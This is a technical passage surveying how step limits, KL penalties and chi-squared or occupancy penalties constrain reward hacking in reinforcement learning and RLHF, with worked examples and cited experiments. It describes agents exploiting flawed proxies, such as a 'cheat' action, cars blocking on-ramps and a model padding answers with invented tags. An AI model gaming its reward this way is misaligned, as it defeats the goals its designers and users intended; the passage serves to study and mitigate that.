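A reference limit differs from a step limit in that it measures the distance from one fixed policy over the whole of training. The three-action example shows how closely the two are related. Each of its steps maximizes the proxy return minus 10 times the KL divergence from the new policy to the current one. According to *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, the best policy under such a penalty with coefficient $\beta$ is proportional to

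$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is the proxy reward. With $\beta=10$ and the current policy as the reference, this is the update in the example. If the agent repeats it $i$ times, the exponents add up to $iR/10$, which is the best policy for a penalty of only $10/i$ towards the original policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this equivalence for any penalty with a reference that moves to the current policy.

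A step limit therefore acts like a reference penalty whose coefficient shrinks to zero as training continues. In the example, the equivalent coefficient after 100 steps is 0.1. A fixed coefficient of 0.26 on departures from the starting policy would have kept the agent at the peak, where the true return is 0.73, but choosing 0.26 requires knowing the true reward.

The total distance also grows faster than the sum of the step limits. The 100 limits of 0.005 add up to 0.5, but the KL divergence of the final policy from the starting policy is 8.7. For small steps in a constant direction, the divergence from the start grows with the square of the number of steps. If a robot's Gaussian policy shifts its mean torque by 0.14 standard deviations in the same direction at each update, each step reaches TRPO's limit of 0.01. After 100 updates, the mean has moved 14 standard deviations, and the divergence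 from the start is about 100.

A reference limit bounds the total distance from the reference policy, but it does not correct the reward either. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such a limit as a last-resort hedge. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that the limit caps performance unless the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good. However, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a limit on the occupancy measure can ensure an improvement in true reward.

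The experiments of Ackermann and colleagues count against the simple equivalence. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts with a learned reward model, and a much larger reward model played the part of the true reward. One version used a fixed KL penalty towards the original model, and the other moved the reference to the current policy every 200 gradient steps. By the larger model's judgement, the moving reference beat reference summaries more often in three of four cases:

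| Model | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On Pythia 1B, no weaker fixed penalty matched the moving reference. A penalty that shrank as $\beta/i$ also fell short, even though it has the same optimum as the moving reference in every round. At a point where theory predicts equal proxy rewards, the two methods reached similar proxy rewards, but the moving reference gave a significantly higher true reward.

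Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. Within each round, the proxy reward rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues, the policy settles where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward, and there the reward model's errors on the policy's outputs also shrink. This is evidence that a moving limit can reduce the damage from a wrong reward, but the improvement bounds don't describe this mechanism. The mechanism depends on hundreds of gradient steps against the same reference, whereas TRPO moves its reference at every update. On a second task, following general instructions, the moving reference did better than the fixed one for one model size and worse for two.

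### What the limits were for

The papers that introduced step limits give other reasons for them. Achiam and colleagues write that step limits matter because neural network policies are known to collapse after bad updates. Schulman and colleagues want a robust way to take large steps, and they contrast their limit with an earlier one by Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, which kept the policy where a learned model of the environment was valid. TRPO does not learn such a model, so it does not need that kind of limit.

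Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) write in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that Kakade and Langford did not intend conservative policy iteration to be implemented as a safe algorithm, and that its analysis was meant to give insight into how the method scales to larger problems. As evidence, they cite Kakade's thesis, which specifies the number of trajectories per update only up to an unknown constant. On their own small grid problem, the algorithm needed more trajectories to change the policy once than their plots covered.

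Thomas and colleagues guard against bad estimates without a step limit. The user sets a minimum return and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of choosing a policy that falls short of it. The algorithm picks one candidate policy using a fifth of the recorded trajectories and tests it once on the rest. If it tested two candidates on the same data and accepted any that passed, that probability could rise to $2\delta$, and a search over thousands would make the test worthless. Testing on held-out data keeps the optimizer from exploiting chance errors in its estimates. But the test uses the recorded rewards, so a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward function can still pass.

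### What slow change is worth

Slow change gives people time to notice a problem if they have a measure of the true reward other than the proxy. In the three-action example, true return falls by at most 0.075 in any one step. A greedy agent would switch to "cheat" in one update, and its true return would drop from 0.10 to −2.

Suppose a designer scores the true reward of 300 sampled actions every ten steps. Between steps 40 and 50 the true return falls from 0.73 to 0.58, a drop of a little over two standard errors of the comparison. By step 60 it is 0.13, and the drop since step 40 is almost seven standard errors. The designer can then go back to the policy from step 40. If checks happen every $m$ updates, the true loss between two checks is at most $2m\alpha\max|E|/(1-\gamma)^2$. Larger steps or a longer horizon therefore require more frequent checks, and at TRPO's settings the bound allows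 an arbitrary loss even between successive updates.

A KL limit also restricts how suddenly a new behaviour can appear. If the old policy never takes some action in a state and the new policy takes it with probability $q$, the KL divergence from old to new is at least $-\ln(1-q)$. A limit of 0.01 in that state keeps $q$ below about 1%. If the action is available at each of 100 steps, however, up to about 63% of runs can contain it after one update. An observer could notice the action at that rate, but too late if a single occurrence does irreparable harm. Since TRPO limits only the average divergence across states, the new action can be much more common in a rarely visited state.

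The check has to be independent of the proxy, because the proxy can keep improving after true performance has peaked. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with a second language model grading the answers. The grades rose sharply, but the share of correct answers on a test set peaked early, and the model began to fill its answers with extra brackets and invented tags.

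A designer who cannot measure the true reward needs a bound on how wrong the proxy can be, and Karwowski and colleagues show how to use one. Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing the differences that affect all policies equally. The agent divides each increase in proxy return by the distance it moved in occupancy measure, and stops once this ratio falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy reward vector. This rule prevented a fall in true return in all their experiments. But it stops as soon as return could fall under any reward within $\theta$ of the proxy, and it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. If the true angle is larger than $\theta$, the policy can do as badly as it would without the rule.

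The designer can also check each new starting point by measuring the reward again as the policy moves. In the three-action example, a sample of 1,000 actions from the starting policy has a 90% chance of containing no "cheat", so the error would probably go unnoticed. At step 20 the chance is under 4%, while the true return is still only 0.013 below the proxy return. If the designer corrects the reward for "cheat" at that point, the same updates lead to a true return of almost 1 at step 100 instead of −1.87. Small steps help because they give the designer a chance to find the faulty action before it becomes common enough to do much harm.

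Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated measurement on language models. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrained the proxy reward model and optimized the policy again. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. In the first round, the true reward collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training the proxy on data from all rounds worked best. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and true reward remained after four.

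The results were most reliable when each round restarted from the original model and kept only the improved reward model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, as an agent with a step limit does, the divergence from the original model accumulated over the rounds. The policy over-optimized the proxy again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the reward model was trained on new data each time.

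## Limits on distance from a fixed reference policy

The most common reference limit is the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train the language model to maximize

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and each unit of divergence from it costs $\beta$ units of proxy reward. Some developers adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value.

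### What a KL limit bounds without knowledge of the proxy

Suppose that the true reward of a response always lies in an interval of width $w$, and that the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$. By Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. At worst, that share of the responses moves from the best possible reward to the worst, so

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)\ \ge\ J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})-w\sqrt{K/2}.$$

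This inequality does not involve the proxy, so it holds however wrong the proxy is. In the three-action example, the true rewards of "idle", "work" and "cheat" are 0, 1 and −2, so $w=3$. A limit of $K=0.1$ keeps the loss of true reward below 0.67 throughout training.

In a task with many steps, $K$ must be the divergence between occupancy measures, whereas developers usually limit the divergence between action probabilities. If the action probabilities of two policies differ by an average KL divergence of $\kappa$ over the states that one of them visits, the divergence between their occupancy measures is at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, because divergences add up along a run. With $\kappa=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this gives $K\le1$, and the loss is at most $71w$ when returns can range over $100w$. The same calculation covers a single TRPO update, but TRPO limits the size of each step, so a new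 loss of this size is possible at every update, whereas a limit on distance from a fixed reference allows it only once.

This inequality limits the damage but gives no reason to expect a gain. That requires an assumption about the proxy.

### A guaranteed gain when the rewards correlate

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, defines a proxy as a reward that has a correlation $r>0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount in states and actions that the reference policy rarely visits.

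Let $d_\pi(s,a)=d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ be the occupancy measure of $\pi$, and let $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under $d_{\text{ref}}$. Measure the gains over the reference policy per discounted step and in standard deviations:

$$G_{\text{proxy}}=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\big(J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}},$$

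and likewise $G_{\text{true}}$. The distance between the occupancy measures is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d_\pi(s,a)-d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

It is zero when the two are equal, and infinite if $\pi$ ever does something that the reference policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(G_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

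For the proof, shift and scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under $d_{\text{ref}}$, and call them $\tilde z$ (proxy) and $z$ (true). Then $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ are the averages of $\tilde z$ and $z$ under $d_\pi$. The best linear prediction of $\tilde z$ from $z$ is $rz$, and the remainder $e=\tilde z-rz$ has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under $d_{\text{ref}}$. Hence

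$$G_{\text{proxy}}-r\,G_{\text{true}}=\sum_{s,a}(d_\pi-d_{\text{ref}})\,e=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi-d_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{ref}}}}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{ref}}}\;e.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Rearranging gives the theorem.

In the three-action example, the starting policy almost never plays "cheat", so the two rewards have a correlation of 0.991 under that policy. The table shows the theorem applied to the policies on the training path, with gains in units of reward.

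| Steps | Proxy gain | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 26 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 1.17 | 806 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 80 | 1.65 | 5,601 | −1.351 | −1.346 |

The bound is nearly exact because almost all of the proxy's error and of the later change in the policy concern the same action. The guaranteed gain peaks at step 40, one step after the true return. A designer who knew $r$ could therefore stop at nearly the right step without measuring the true return again.

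The main difficulty is estimating the correlation $r$. Even 1,000 sampled actions from the starting policy will probably contain no "cheat". The proxy and the true reward then agree on every sampled action, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the penalty disappears. At step 100 the theorem would appear to guarantee a true gain of 1.86, although the true return has fallen by 1.97. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a learned reward with a mean squared error below $\epsilon\sigma_{\text{true}}^2$ under the reference policy has $r\ge1-\epsilon$, but an estimate of that error from samples can miss rare actions in the same way.

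The bound can also fail to guarantee any improvement. For every $r$ strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the right-hand side is never positive for any policy. For every such $r$, they also construct problems in which the policy that maximizes the bound is truly optimal. The designer has to compute the bound to find out whether a given task allows a guaranteed gain.

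### Why the chi-squared divergence does better than KL

The theorem suggests training the policy to maximize the proxy return minus $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the three-action example, the coefficient of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 0.040. The best policy under this objective plays "work" 99.1% of the time, "cheat" 0.9% of the time and "idle" never. Its true return is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

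No KL penalty towards the same starting policy gets above 0.73. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each action's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the proxy reward. Since "cheat" has twice the proxy reward of "work", its multiplier is the square of the one for "work". Any penalty weak enough to make "work" common therefore also makes "cheat" common.

The two divergences penalize rare actions differently. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the factor by which an action has become more common, while the chi-squared divergence depends on the factor itself. Between steps 40 and 60 of the example, the KL divergence from the starting policy rises from 1.7 to 3.6, while $\chi^2$ grows thirtyfold.

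### Using the current policy as the reference

The theorem holds for any reference policy, including the current one, so it also applies to an agent with a step limit. The correlation must then be measured under the current policy, and it changes during training. In the three-action example it falls from 0.99 at the start to 0.90 at step 20, 0.61 at step 30, zero at step 39 and −0.94 at step 60.

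For a small update like those in the example, $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ are nearly equal, so the guaranteed true gain is positive as long as $r$ is. At step 20, the theorem guarantees that the next update raises the true return by at least 0.016, and the actual rise is 0.023. A designer who remeasured the correlation $r$ after each update and stopped when it reached zero would stop at the peak of the true return. With many states, the change in the occupancy measure is less closely aligned with the proxy reward, and a small update can have a negative bound even when $r$ is positive.

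### Limits on actions and limits on occupancy

Developers can compute the divergence between action probabilities directly from the two policies, but there is no such formula for the divergence between occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues prove, however, that penalizing the divergence between action probabilities cannot give a guarantee like the one above. For any $r$, any divergence from the broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function that scales the penalty, there is a problem in which some policy has a higher penalized proxy return than the reference policy but a lower true return.

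The construction has four states. The true and proxy rewards are both +1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the agent never leaves either state. In the third state the true reward is +1 and the proxy reward is −1, and in the fourth the true reward is −1 and the proxy reward is +1. The reference policy moves from the third state to the fourth with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and the new policy does so with probability $2(1-\gamma)$.

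With $\gamma=0.99$ and $r=0.9$, the new policy leaves the third state with probability 0.02 per step instead of 0.01. The KL divergence in that state is 0.004, well within TRPO's limit of 0.01. But the agent spends a third less time in the third state, so the proxy return rises by 1.66 while the true return falls by 1.66. A KL penalty would need a coefficient of about 250 to make this change unattractive, and about 2,600 at $\gamma=0.999$, so no single coefficient works for every horizon. The occupancy bound still holds, but it allows a loss of up to 1.79 and so does not guarantee a gain.

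This result also covers step limits, since the current policy can serve as the reference. A limit on actions still bounds the loss, through the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the first calculation of this section, but it does not guarantee that a proxy gain is also a true gain.

For chat models that answer a single prompt, the two divergences are equal if the whole response counts as one action. For KL, they are equal even if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once developers train models on multi-turn conversations or tasks that use tools.

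They tested the penalties in five settings where training on the proxy alone ends badly:

- In traffic control, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles and the true reward is short commutes. The trained cars block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic flows freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
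- In a small grid world, a robot that waters tomatoes also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.
- In the chat setting, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one plays the part of the true reward.

The penalty on occupancy divergence uses a second network, trained to distinguish the states and actions of the current policy from those of the reference policy. The penalty is subtracted from the reward wherever the network classifies the states and actions as the current policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands. Higher is better throughout.

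| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Occupancy $\chi^2$ | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as action KL | 16.94 | not run |

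The glucose result shows most clearly why occupancy matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes similar actions, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. An action penalty strong enough to prevent this also prevented any improvement.

The advantage is smaller elsewhere. In traffic control, the action penalties did nearly as well, and a chi-squared penalty on the states alone reached only −2.18. In the pandemic simulator, every penalized policy did far worse than one trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at the coefficient that scored best on the true reward, which a designer cannot see in practice. They do find that the chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, which makes a good one easier to choose.

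### Rare responses with enormous proxy rewards

The bounds so far depend on the range of the true reward or the variance of the two rewards. Kwa and colleagues study the case where the proxy's errors have no such limit. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than $e^{-ax}$ for every $a>0$ as $x$ grows. If $X$ is heavy-tailed, then $U$ normally is too, and a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays close to zero.

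They construct such a policy in the following way. Take the responses of the reference policy whose proxy reward exceeds some high threshold $t$. Raise their total probability to $c/t$, keeping their proportions among themselves, and scale down all other responses to make room. Since each of these responses is worth more than $t$, the average proxy reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

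$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed $U$ the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as $t$ increases.

For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, and let $c=10$. At $t=10{,}000$, the new policy gives a response from the tail above $t$ one time in a thousand. This raises the average proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.02. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the gain is the same and the divergence is 0.0003. If the probability fell as $e^{-x}$ instead, a gain of 10 by this method would require a KL divergence of about 10 at any high threshold.

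In the first case, the policy behaves as before 99.9% of the time, so its true reward barely changes. If the true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference policy, its mean can change by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, or $0.2\sigma$ here. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, where proxy reward grows without limit but true reward is no higher than the original model's. The name refers to training achieving nothing, since the small KL divergence still rules out a large average loss of true reward.

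A limit on chi-squared divergence would rule out this policy, whose divergence is about a million at $t=10{,}000$ and grows with $t$. But this depends on the variance of the proxy reward. If the proxy reward exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-1.5}$, its variance is infinite and the policy's chi-squared divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows.

Kwa and colleagues claim that if a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that it has no upper bound. The last step of their printed proof assumes this conclusion, but a direct argument covers the main case. Let the proxy reward be $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ weights each response's reference probability by $e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. If $V$ and $X$ are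 independent and $e^{X/\beta}$ has a finite average, the second factor does not affect the distribution of $V$, so the true reward is the same as with a perfect proxy and the same $\beta$. If $V$ is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, its average rises by $\sigma^2/\beta$. The argument fails for an error with an exponential tail, which is light-tailed by their definition, once $\beta$ is small enough to make the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ infinite.

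Independence is a strong condition, and an error that averages zero for every value of $V$ is not enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, $V$ is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. A very high proxy reward then almost always comes from a large error on a mediocre response, so selecting for high proxy reward brings the average true reward back to zero.

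Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models. Rewards looked approximately normal for a model based on Pythia 1.4B on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and for Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from Llama 7B-chat but an average reward less than 0.03 higher. They conclude that these models' rewards are probably light-tailed, though they could not search the whole space of sequences.

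Light-tailed, independent errors should not make true reward fall, yet over-optimization is common in language-model training. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors depend on the true reward, so responses that exploit the proxy are also worse. They also caution that the policies in their construction are only one family among many that score well, and that training may not find them. A bounded reward function rules these policies out, but if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent's profits, clipping it removes the incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

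The construction also satisfies a step limit of 0.01, since its divergence is only 0.0003, so a single update could in principle add any amount of proxy reward. However, an agent that learns from its own samples must first sample a response with very high proxy reward, and in the example the old policy produces one with probability $10^{-12}$ at the lower threshold. If the agent does find a rare response by chance, that response can become common within a few updates.

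### The angle between two reward functions

Karwowski and colleagues measure the quality of a proxy reward by its angle to the true reward, which requires no reference policy. When an update moves the policy's occupancy measure, the change in true return equals the length of that move times the length of the true reward vector times the cosine of the angle between the move and the vector.

The stopping rule from the previous section follows from this. Suppose that an update moves the occupancy measure at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy reward, and that the angle between the true and proxy rewards is at most $\theta$. In the worst case, the angle between the update and the true reward is $\varphi+\theta$. The true return can fall only if this angle exceeds 90 degrees, which is equivalent to $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. The rule amounts to checking this condition, because the proxy gain divided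 by the distance moved equals $\cos\varphi$ times the length of the proxy vector.

An agent that always moves in the steepest direction turns away from the proxy each time it reaches a new face of the polytope of possible occupancy measures, so $\varphi$ never decreases, and once the test fails it keeps failing. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, for any optimizer whose $\varphi$ never decreases, stopping at the first failure gives the best worst-case return of any policy along the path.

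The three-action example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The occupancy measures form a triangle with a policy at each corner. The angle between the proxy and the true reward in this triangle is 131 degrees, although their correlation under the starting policy is 0.991. The angle gives "cheat" the same weight as the other actions, while the correlation gives it almost none. When the angle is above 90 degrees, no update is safe in the worst case, so a designer who knew the angle would not train on this proxy and would miss the gain of 0.63.

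The geometric account predicts the wrong path in this example. The steepest direction for the proxy goes straight from "idle" to "cheat", and the true return falls along it from the first step. But the update in the example multiplies probabilities, so it cannot quickly raise the probability of an action that starts at 0.0001. The policy therefore moves along the edge from "idle" to "work" before it turns towards "cheat". Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to follow roughly the steepest path, and their experiments started from the uniform policy, where no action is rare.

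The test from Karwowski and colleagues applies to any two policies, so it also works unchanged with step limits. It restricts the direction of an update instead of its length, and a designer could run it after each TRPO update. In practice, this is difficult because the agent must estimate the occupancy measure before and after the update, which is resource-intensive and noisy, and the designer needs a reliable upper limit on $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from expert judgements of the true reward or from the amount of data used to train a learned one.

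### KL penalties in language-model training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested directly whether a KL penalty improves the true reward. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of human judgement. It labelled pairs of responses, proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels, and PPO trained a language model on each proxy. With $D=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the true reward followed the curve

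$$R(D)=D\,(a-b\ln D),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants and the original model scores zero. The curve rises to a peak at $\ln D=a/b-1$ and then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the peak came later and was higher.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the penalized runs reached higher proxy rewards at a given KL distance, but the same true reward as runs without the penalty. The penalty only made the true reward level off sooner, as stopping training early would have done. On this evidence, the true reward depends on the KL distance at which training ends, and the penalty adds no further benefit. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

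In the same paper, the KL divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, as it does for small steps in a constant direction. PPO's own limit on each update made this growth much slower, and it appeared to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty towards the original model. Gao and colleagues write that they do not know why. The later experiments with a moving reference, described in the previous section, are consistent with this result and suggest one explanation, but neither set of experiments gives a bound on the loss.

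Gao and colleagues also compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference policy is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or about 10 for $n=60{,}000$. PPO reached the same proxy reward at a much larger KL divergence. A limit that suits one method can therefore be much too loose or too strict for another.

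*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of the true reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in $D$ fitted about as well as the formula.

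Neither paper tells a developer how large a KL limit a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random share $p$ of the responses relevant, and the developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. For any way of using this data, the gain in true reward over the original model is at most

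$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the same limit that bounded the change in true reward in the heavy-tailed example. The other part holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of which are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, and the best of $n$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

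The formula suggests setting $K$ near $\ln(pM)$. A smaller limit wastes data. Divergence beyond about $\ln(pM)$ cannot raise the upper bound on true reward, although the proxy reward can keep rising. The largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues has 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts, with 600 different responses to each prompt. If a thousandth of the responses are relevant to each prompt, the useful limit is $\ln601\approx6.4$ and the largest possible gain is $3.6\sigma$. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise that maximum by only 5%.

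They tested the form of this law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in the amount of data. The theoretical model leaves out much of what makes real proxies fail. It treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so nothing the developer learns about one response carries over to a similar one.

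A limit of this kind applies to the whole response and the whole of training, so updates that stay within a step limit can quickly exceed it. Because KL divergence adds up over tokens, an update with an average divergence of 0.01 per token, TRPO's usual limit per action, produces a divergence of 10 over a 1,000-token response. That single update exceeds the 6.4 that the preference data could support.
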